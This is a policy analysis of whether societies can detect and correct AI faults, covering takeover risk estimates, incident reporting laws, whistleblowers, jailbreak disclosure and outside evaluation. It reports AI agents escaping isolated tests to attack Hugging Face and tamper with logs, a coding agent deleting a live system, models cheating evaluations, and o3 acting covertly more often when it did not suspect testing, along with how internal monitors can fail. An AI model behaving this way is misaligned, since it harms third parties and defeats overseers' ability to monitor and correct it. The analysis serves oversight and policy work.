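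Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that these models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents ended up in control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, the main differences being that the agents would also treat people as obstacles and aim for complete control.

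Nobody knows how likely this is. Christiano says that any figure is a subjective opinion, and his own estimates have changed quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In a November interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he thought the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the risk at roughly 50%.

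Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help settle whether it is. They expect organisations to give an AI system important powers only after it has done well in less important work, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would never be given such powers. A system that behaves well only until it has power would pass this test, but they consider deception an engineering problem that developers can work on by looking inside the model and using other AI to detect the deception.

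The Hugging Face break-in weakens this defence because the agents were still being tested when they attacked another company, so they did damage before anyone had decided to trust them with important work. But OpenAI contained the agents and the harm was small, which gives the defence some support. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, thinks many people's disagreement with Christiano is about whether such an incident could grow until nobody could reverse it. He lists some milder outcomes, such as an AI stopping once it has secured its reward, or people noticing the problem while undoing it is still practical.

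The second premise fails for a takeover itself, so correction would have to work on the smaller faults that came before it. Suppose three such faults precede a takeover, and a society corrects each with a probability of 0.32, the starting value in the chain calculation. The chance that it corrects at least one is 1 − 0.68³, or 69%. This is far too low for a failure that nobody can undo, and it is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the earlier faults occur at all, that they are independent, and that correcting one removes the underlying cause. If a model responds to correction by hiding its cheating better, the cause remains and the next fault is harder to see.

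### Developers as their own correctors

Developers have the logs, the models and the engineers, so they are the obvious people to find and fix a fault. They also sometimes pause their own work, as OpenAI did when it interrupted its largest training run because of Astra's skill at hacking. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, points out that labs need nobody's permission to slow down (Hindustan Times, *Making AI safer is not impossible*).

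Markets can reward this kind of care. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving car companies. Waymo had a cautious safety culture and pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

However, regulation also contributed to the outcome in this example. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. They also list industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which companies cut corners on safety to compete until regulation made them bear the cost.

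Self-correction works best when the developer suffers from the fault. A developer whose agent deletes customers' files loses those customers, so it has a strong reason to fix the agent. It has much less reason to act on harms spread thinly across a society because, as Kolt points out, it does not bear them. These harms are also harder to prove. After a transport accident, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media feeds have done to society.

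Competition weakens self-correction further. A company that delays a release may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI released Astra even though testers had said they could not determine whether the model was safe. That decision may have been defensible, but OpenAI stood to gain from the release and also decided how much doubt was acceptable.

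Outsiders could not correct faults alone either. Christiano complained in his second lecture that companies hold the key information, according to Infobae. A regulator without that information would miss most faults. The third premise claims only that correction depends partly on outsiders. They matter most when a fault hurts people who are not the developer's customers, or when fixing it would mean falling behind a rival.

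### Losing the capacity and rebuilding it

A society can lose its outside capacity through budget cuts or changes of mandate like those at the FDA and AISI. Chan and colleagues add that as AI takes over more of the work of AI research, people lose opportunities to find problems and the expertise to recognise them. Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review it, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Replacing lost capacity takes time, and Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

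There may be enough time anyway if AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and using those products across the economy. Invention may be quick, but in their view most benefits and risks come with use, which spreads over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electric power. Factories saw little gain in productivity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Generative AI seems to have spread faster, since 40% of American adults were using it by August 2024. But most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The lag is even longer where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 ways in which organisations use software to predict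 people's behaviour and make decisions about them, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. If they are right, a society that had let its oversight weaken could rebuild it while AI was still spreading.

However, slow diffusion offers little protection from harms that don't depend on wide adoption. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a single company's test. Automating AI research requires only a handful of companies to change how they work, and they have done so quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development while people supervised it only in broad terms, and that by August this share had reached 26%. Both figures are the company's own. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor, writing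 before most of this happened, named the speed of adoption as a key measure to watch, and adoption in this industry has been very fast.

Their account is much more convincing for hospitals, courts and banks, where a society will usually have years to see how a system behaves. Even there, they admit that regulators already struggle to keep up with technology. They also recommend much of what the four premises support, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, mandatory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers. They consider these measures worthwhile however AI turns out. So people who disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is can still support much of this capacity, especially the ability to notice and evaluate.

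### An intelligence explosion and the time to respond

Institutions would have the least time to respond in an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. AI systems would do the work of researchers and produce better systems, which would then do more and better research. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, analysed this possibility in September 2026.

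Good ideas also become harder to find as a field advances, which works against the loop. Chan and colleagues express this balance as r, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

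If AI progress became ten times faster, an eight-month correction cycle would span as much progress as almost seven years at today's pace. An institution that kept working at its usual speed would be judging systems several generations out of date.

These estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop, and note that training runs, which can take three months or more, might slow it down. In his second lecture, Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from one half two months earlier, but he had low confidence in the data.

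The lost time would matter more for some harms than for others. In cybersecurity, AI might speed up both attack and defence, so defenders could keep pace. Biology is less symmetrical. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

Faster progress would also weaken oversight. Chan and colleagues regard using AI to oversee AI reliably as an unsolved problem, and they report that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. They also fear that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. This would make the crude repairs less useful, because withdrawing the faulty model would leave the fault in the models it had helped build.

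Chan and colleagues give several reasons why things might go better, including that AI may greatly surpass people in a few fields long before it does so in general, and that it could speed up safety research and the work of institutions. But they doubt that ordinary policymaking could keep up with an explosion, so they want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. Current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what the companies must report. If an explosion is possible, the fourth premise becomes much more demanding, because a capacity that takes years to build has to be in place before the explosion begins.

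### A power that others could misuse

Another risk is that a government could justify almost any power over the AI industry by arguing that a society should be able to constrain AI even when nobody knows of a hazard. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

Leading companies might also welcome rules that keep out competitors. According to Hindustan Times, Sacks regards their calls for government intervention as requests for such protection. Aiden Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set safety standards for the whole world. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants at least a waiver from competition law, so that the authorities do not treat a joint slowdown as collusion. That risk is real, because competitors who agree to hold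 back a product for everyone's safety can look like a cartel.

Badly chosen constraints can reduce correction capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that limit who can build powerful AI, such as compulsory licences and bans on downloadable models. If many products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And when only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs, so fewer people can notice a fault. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

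These objections narrow the conclusion without defeating it. The argument supports keeping the ability to constrain AI systems, but using that ability against a particular system should normally require evidence about that system. The four premises also apply to the overseers. Nobody will foresee every abuse of their power, early discovery makes abuses easier to undo, and discovery often depends on courts and journalists whose independence is slow to rebuild. Anyone who accepts the argument for checks on developers should therefore reject a power over AI that nobody outside the government can review.

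The design of a rule also affects whom it protects. Chan and colleagues suggest that the strictest reporting and auditing requirements should apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier or exceed a capability threshold. A rule tied to the frontier burdens the leading companies and spares newcomers, the opposite of what an incumbent seeking protection would want.

### When prevention must come first

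In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described the choice between prevention and correction in general terms. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and recovering from them. He mostly preferred resilience, because precautions against a predicted danger are wasted if a different one arrives, and a rule that forbids every step until someone has proved it safe also stops people from learning what is dangerous. He thought anticipation suited dangers that people can predict well and know how to address.

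Wildavsky's reasoning fits the unforeseen faults of the first premise, which people can only correct afterwards. But people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it with the means to respond, so it also matters whether they can undo the harm. If they can, correction is usually enough, and easy precautions are a bonus. If they can foresee a harm but could not undo it, prevention has to come first. This applies to a model that would help someone make a dangerous virus. It also applies to publishing such a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

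Harms that are both irreversible and hard to foresee are the worst case for either strategy. The remaining option is to advance in smaller steps and build the capacity before taking each one. Christiano recommends roughly this. He would probably slow development now, until security, governance and risk management are good enough for developers to slow down later, when it matters. He worries that if a company built a very powerful system but delayed using it for safety reasons, someone might steal it and the delay would achieve little.

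The first and third premises hold fairly generally, while the second and fourth depend heavily on the kind of harm. The table gives a rough judgement for five kinds.

| Kind of harm | Is it hard to foresee? | Can people repair it if they find it early? | Does correction need outsiders? | Would rebuilding the capacity take too long? | What should come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions in hospitals, banks and offices | Often | Usually | Partly | Often not, because adoption is slow | Correction |
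| Harm spread thinly across society | Often | Partly, because causes are hard to prove | Yes | Probably | Correction, with early collection of evidence |
| Agents that break out of a test and attack others | In its details | So far | Yes | Yes | Correction, with strong containment |
| AI help in making a biological weapon | Less so | Hardly, once a pathogen spreads | Yes | Yes | Prevention |
| Takeover by AI systems | In its details | Only at the stage of earlier, smaller faults | Yes | Yes | Prevention, and correction of those earlier faults |

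Prevention in the last two rows still relies on outsiders, because a developer that has spent heavily on a model is poorly placed to judge alone whether it is dangerous enough to hold back. The same evaluators and regulators who correct ordinary faults would have to do this work, with far less room for error.

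## How faults and incidents come to light

Evaluators and regulators can act only on faults they hear about. A developer's staff usually know the most about them, but in 2026 outsiders also learned about frontier systems from the victims of attacks, from employees who spoke to reporters, and once from a misconfigured publishing system.

### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which were supposed to be taking isolated cybersecurity tests at the time. METR published its investigation of the agents' behaviour on August 26.

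A less visible incident involved unauthorised access at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | Access at Medicare | OpenAI does not know |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI has not traced the attack |
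| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public knows that it happened |
| July 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | OpenAI knows the cause |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare access | The Australian government has yet to hear |
| August 26 | METR reports on the Hugging Face attack | The public has an outside account of the agents' behaviour |
| September 10 | The Australian government hears about Medicare | 84 days have passed since the access |

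When a victim complains publicly, the developer learns the date and target of the incident and has a strong reason to search its records. Without a complaint, the developer has to find the incident among everything else its agents did.

The Medicare delay had two parts, which need different remedies. Until some time in August OpenAI did not know about the access, so a duty to report it would have changed nothing, though closer monitoring of its own systems might have. After that OpenAI knew and the government did not, for somewhere between 10 and 40 days. A reporting deadline could have shortened that part. (The length of such delays could also serve as a measure of correction capacity.)

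Victims may disclose an incident because they need help or owe their customers an explanation, but embarrassment and fear of being sued can keep them quiet. They also often cannot tell what caused the incident. In November 2026, an attack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that his office was still basing that judgement on the attack's speed and nature while investigations continued.

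People outside a laboratory hear about a fault through seven main channels. Two of these are victims and open-source intelligence, which means investigation using publicly available data.

| Channel | Who holds the information | Why they share or withhold it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's disclosure | Staff with access to models and logs | They want trust, but fear lawsuits and rivals | Faults the company has overlooked or would rather not discuss |
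| Victim's report | The organisation that suffered the harm | It wants help, but fears embarrassment | The cause, and harm spread thinly over many people |
| Mandatory report | The developer | The law demands it, but the developer interprets the law | Anything below the legal threshold |
| Whistleblower | Employees | Conscience, against the risk to a career | Whatever that employee's job does not touch |
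| Outside researcher | People who test models | Safety and reputation, against legal risk | Models that researchers cannot use |
| Open-source intelligence | Anyone who collects public traces | Curiosity or public duty, if someone pays for it | Private logs and activity inside a company |
| Press | Reporters and their sources | Public interest, mixed with the sources' motives | Claims that nobody can check |

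### What developers see and share

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for sharing information that only developers have. Developers would report details of development, such as upcoming training runs, only to governments. They would share information about risks and harms, and about the measures against them, with governments, independent experts and other developers. A company would see its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to join.

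The proposal covers near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Public collections mostly leave these out. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. The omission is serious because a near miss reveals a fault while it is still easy to fix. Near misses are also the easiest events for a developer to keep to itself, since there is no victim to complain.

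Developers have honest reasons to disclose faults, such as wanting to warn others. But if disclosure is voluntary, the company that discloses the most can look the most dangerous. Requiring every company to disclose faults removes this disadvantage.

Developers can also fail to notice what their own systems do. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes how researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI pieced together a typical developer's controls from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI says that a strong reasoning model reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, about 30 minutes after it occurs. At Anthropic, several layers of monitoring feed into a human review of about 30 summaries a week. A warning may arrive after the company has accepted the agent's code.

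Half an hour is short compared with a three-day attack, so speed is probably not the main weakness in that kind of monitoring. A monitor may fail to recognise a problem after a developer switches to a new model, because its rules were written for the old one and stay in use until someone updates them. Human reviewers tend to accept the intent an agent states when it explains its work. Over months, they also come to judge what looks normal by the agent's own code and tests. The researchers worked from descriptions of how the controls should operate, so actual practice could be better or worse.

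### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the channels in the table are unavailable when a developer uses a model only internally. Outside researchers cannot test the model, customers cannot publish odd conversations with it, and people it harms may not know it exists. The developer, its employees and any embedded evaluators are then almost the only sources of information.

This stage of internal use can last for weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The public learned of the model earlier than Anthropic intended because the company had misconfigured its web content management system, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, but a society can't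 rely on such accidents.

On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote to warn the prime minister about the problem. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) appeared the next day, partly at Burnham's request.

The letter warns that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, according to a summary by Inc. Russia, a business magazine. Governments and independent researchers therefore risk finding out very late what AI can do. If the public sees each model six months late and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the best unreleased models can complete tasks nearly three times as long as the best public ones can (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8).

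An internal fault could affect a company's next models before anyone outside the company hears of it. Each OpenAI researcher directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the letter. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies must use other AI systems to check them, and errors those systems miss can affect the next generation of models.

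The AI Security Institute drew much of this evidence from the developers' own figures. Its directors said they were "highly uncertain" about whether AI would outpace oversight, and they acknowledged that shortages of computing power or data might slow progress. Their point about information would hold even if progress slowed, because to judge the risks, outsiders would still need to know which models companies were using internally.

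Some secrecy is reasonable, because announcing an unreleased model with strong hacking skills also tells thieves what to steal. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began a limited release. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers suggest a sensible compromise in which developers publish redacted or combined indicators and give the complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

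The AI Security Institute planned to publish draft standards within weeks, covering monitoring and openness about automated research. The standards would be voluntary, so a developer could still withhold the information outsiders most needed.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Three sets of rules cover incident reporting by developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act, which include reporting serious incidents without undue delay.

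| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Triggers | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | Largely modelled on California's | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
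| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

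It is unclear whether SB 53 would require a report of the Hugging Face break-in. Without a death or injury, the only likely ground for a report is deception. The agents did try to tamper with the records of their actions, but the law counts deception only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That roughly means a risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so that exclusion probably would not apply. The developer would be the first to judge whether the catastrophic risk had risen enough.

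The deadlines would not have helped much either. If all three had run from OpenAI's discovery on July 20, reports would have been due on July 23 under New York's rule, July 25 under the EU code's rule for cybersecurity breaches, and August 4 under California's. Hugging Face had already told the public on July 16. Because each deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. In the Medicare case, none of the deadlines would have started to run before August.

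A report can also go to one government when another needs it. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no general duty to warn another country when a model has entered that country's systems. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it leaves outside researchers with little to study.

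SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A model could be used inside a company for six weeks and then released before the next summary was due. Help Net Security reports that no developer has publicly named a person or team responsible for these assessments and summaries. Someone may well do the work, but an outsider wouldn't know whom to ask. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a provider places on the European market, so it may not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory.

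*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, examines SB 53 a year after it passed. It explains the law as an answer to a dilemma like Collingridge's, in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave society exposed if they wait. California lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence for it and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules.

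The study calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But it also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how officials should sort the reports. Both are basic requirements for a law meant to produce evidence. After a year, California has a channel for reports but less assurance that it will receive the right ones.

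Kolt and colleagues also list four requirements for recipients of reports: secure handling of sensitive information, technical competence, the resources and authority to respond, and independence. An emergency-management office does not necessarily have specialists who can interpret a report about a deceptive model. One of the Carnegie study's writers has since joined the California office, so it is gaining some of that expertise.

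### Employees and the press

Employees can reveal what a developer has left out of its official reports. California's SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and tell them what happens to each complaint.

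This leaves out contractors and many ordinary engineers, who may be the first to see an agent do something strange. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries people at AI companies is legal. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable protection, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous tips. The code of practice lists freedom from retaliation only as one sign of a healthy company culture.

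Employees who speak to journalists have much less legal protection, yet many do it. In November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The article made public a worry about models that nobody outside the companies could test. Incident reports cover only events that have happened, so they would not have included this worry.

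Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but they are a small share of the companies' staff, and people who are alarmed have more reason than others to call a reporter. The article is good evidence of serious concern inside the companies, but weaker evidence about the models themselves. The AI Security Institute's letter a few days later supported the article's account, and the institute had different incentives from the article's sources. The two are not fully independent, though, since both rely on information from inside the same companies.

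Reporters also depend on other people's investigations. In October, TIME covered a report on how companies were trying to build self-improving AI (Perrigo, 2026). It described the report as "a rare look", which suggests that the press normally sees little of this work. News coverage can make a hidden problem hard to ignore, but reporters cannot force a company to hand over its logs.

### Outside researchers and public traces

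Researchers outside the companies find many faults by attacking models. One common attack is a jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper writes from his own experience that each company handles jailbreak reports differently and that non-disclosure agreements can stop researchers from publishing. The company then assesses the finding privately, although it has a reason to play down the severity.

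Testing a model for faults can be risky for researchers. Asking a model for harmful material breaks the developer's terms of use, and developers' promises not to take action against security researchers often exclude jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a serious fault may therefore decide it is safer not to report it. Clear legal protection for good-faith testing would be an easy improvement, though it would not help with models that outsiders cannot use.

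Other outsiders look for traces that AI systems leave in public. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting systems that operate outside human control. They distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources for itself from one that an organisation deploys legitimately but that goes beyond what its operators intended. They think current systems already have the abilities needed for the second case. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

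Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace and give priority to three methods of detection:

- Collecting conversations that users have shared publicly, and searching them for deception or defiance. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way.
- Looking for unexpected connections between computers, in public records of internet addresses and security certificates. This could reveal that an agent has copied itself or contacted a system it should not be using.
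- Comparing what an agent tells its operators with what it does.

The experts considered an agent's output the most reliable clue. They would be suspicious if an agent did far more than a task required, or applied extraordinary skill to a trivial goal. They thought timing was less useful, because an agent can easily imitate human working hours.

A few cloud providers run most frontier models. An agent that uses a model hosted by one of them has to send each step of its reasoning through that provider, so unexplained internet traffic to a provider could show that an agent is running where nobody authorised it.

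According to the paper, none of the three methods requires help from AI companies or intelligence agencies. But it rates the chance of detecting unexpected connections or copying as low without a regulator's access to private data, and acknowledges that much of the most informative evidence is private. An agent running on its developer's own computers may leave no public trace until it reaches someone else's. Open-source work is therefore a useful supplement to access to private data, but can't replace it. Because outsiders can do this work with independent funding, it also provides a check on what companies choose to disclose.

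The methods are also untested on real cases of loss of control because, according to a paper dated June 23, 2026, nobody had confirmed any. The access at Medicare had taken place five days earlier, but OpenAI did not know about it until August. Whether or not that incident counts as loss of control, the delay shows that a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how many there are.

### What a rise in reports means

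Burnham said that Britain saw more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* words the figure more carefully, as attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. That difference matters, because the number of reports depends on two things:

R = N × d

where R is the number of reports, N the number of incidents that happened, and d the share of them that somebody noticed and reported. If reports rise from 10 to 30 a month, incidents may have tripled while d stayed the same. It is also possible that there were 100 incidents in both months and that people reported 30% of them instead of 10%. The society would be in more danger in the one case and better informed in the other.

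In Britain, November had more reports than six earlier months combined, so it had more than six times their monthly average. Because the share of attacks reported cannot exceed 100%, better noticing could explain the whole rise only if victims had earlier reported less than a sixth of attacks. If they had reported 30%, the number of attacks must have grown to more than 1.8 times the earlier average (6 × 0.3 = 1.8).

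This reasoning assumes that people label attacks correctly. After a summer of news about AI agents, a victim may describe an ordinary fast attack as AI-assisted, which would raise the count without any change in what attackers did. But other evidence suggests that the harm grew too. The AI Security Institute's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen below five months by February 2026. A series of technology outages also occurred around the world in November, and outages are hard to hide. Most likely, attacks and attention both increased.

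Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Reports would then rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same, so at first it would be harder to tell whether more reports meant more attacks. A minister who treated each extra report as a failure would give companies a reason to report less.

How incidents came to light matters as well as how many there were. A rising count is mostly good news if developers are finding more faults themselves and reporting them before anyone is hurt, but not if victims keep discovering them first, as at Hugging Face. A falling count would be no easier to interpret, especially if companies were keeping more of their strongest models in-house.

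## Whether outsiders can judge what a system does

A report of a fault is useful only if someone can work out what it means. The developer will usually have its own interpretation, and an outsider who wants to check it needs access to the system, the expertise to examine it, valid tests and the freedom to publish. An evaluator who lacks any of these may reach the wrong conclusion or be unable to share the right one.

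### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers, while one with white-box access can also study its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes a minimum level of access for outside evaluators that includes activations, the raw chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It also proposes parity, meaning that outsiders should get whatever kind of access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Without parity, outsiders may have to confirm a result when they lack the tools used to produce it.

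Time can also limit outsiders' access. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three worked eight hours a day, together they had about seven minutes on site for each of the roughly 1,200 agents. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

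An evaluator with full access to a system can still misjudge a flaw if they lack the right expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a CAISI team found two security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent that year and at first thought attackers could not use them. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A team that knew only conventional computer security might well have reported the flaws as harmless.

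Evaluators also need to know how to run dangerous tests safely. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside organisations. During a routine AISI cyber test, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its test systems.

A test is valid if its score reflects what the evaluators want to know. It may not be valid if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Apollo and OpenAI measured the effect of this awareness on o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by editing the model's written reasoning. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 seldom has such thoughts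 in ordinary use, an evaluator who relied on the unedited runs would have underestimated its rate of covert actions there by almost half.

This experiment required more than black-box access because the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning. Even reading the reasoning reveals only some of the cases in which a model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview, the model wrote that it suspected it was in a test 0.8% of the time, while measurements of its activations revealed an unwritten suspicion 6.5% of the time. Apollo has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but these results support its case.

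AISI's tests of unreleased models indicate that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). After interviewing 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommended in *Loss of Oversight* that developers track and publish such changes themselves. This would give outsiders some warning of when to stop trusting a method.

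A good test score can be misleading too. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff have to read what a model did before they can trust its score.

Outside evaluators may examine a system and still be unable to tell the public all they found. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The two worked under escort, viewed code and documentation on devices that never left the building, and spoke to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers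 could not tell how much was missing. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Developers had a similar say over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. One great advantage over ordinary pre-release testing is that a developer can't escape examination by keeping its best model in-house, because METR assesses the company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

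Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because announcing a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. In its September 2026 principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A fixed deadline would stop a company from using such a delay to block publication indefinitely.

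### Why tests run out

Even a valid test stops being informative once the best models pass nearly all of it. METR warned about time horizons above 16 hours because the test suite used to measure them had few tasks that long.

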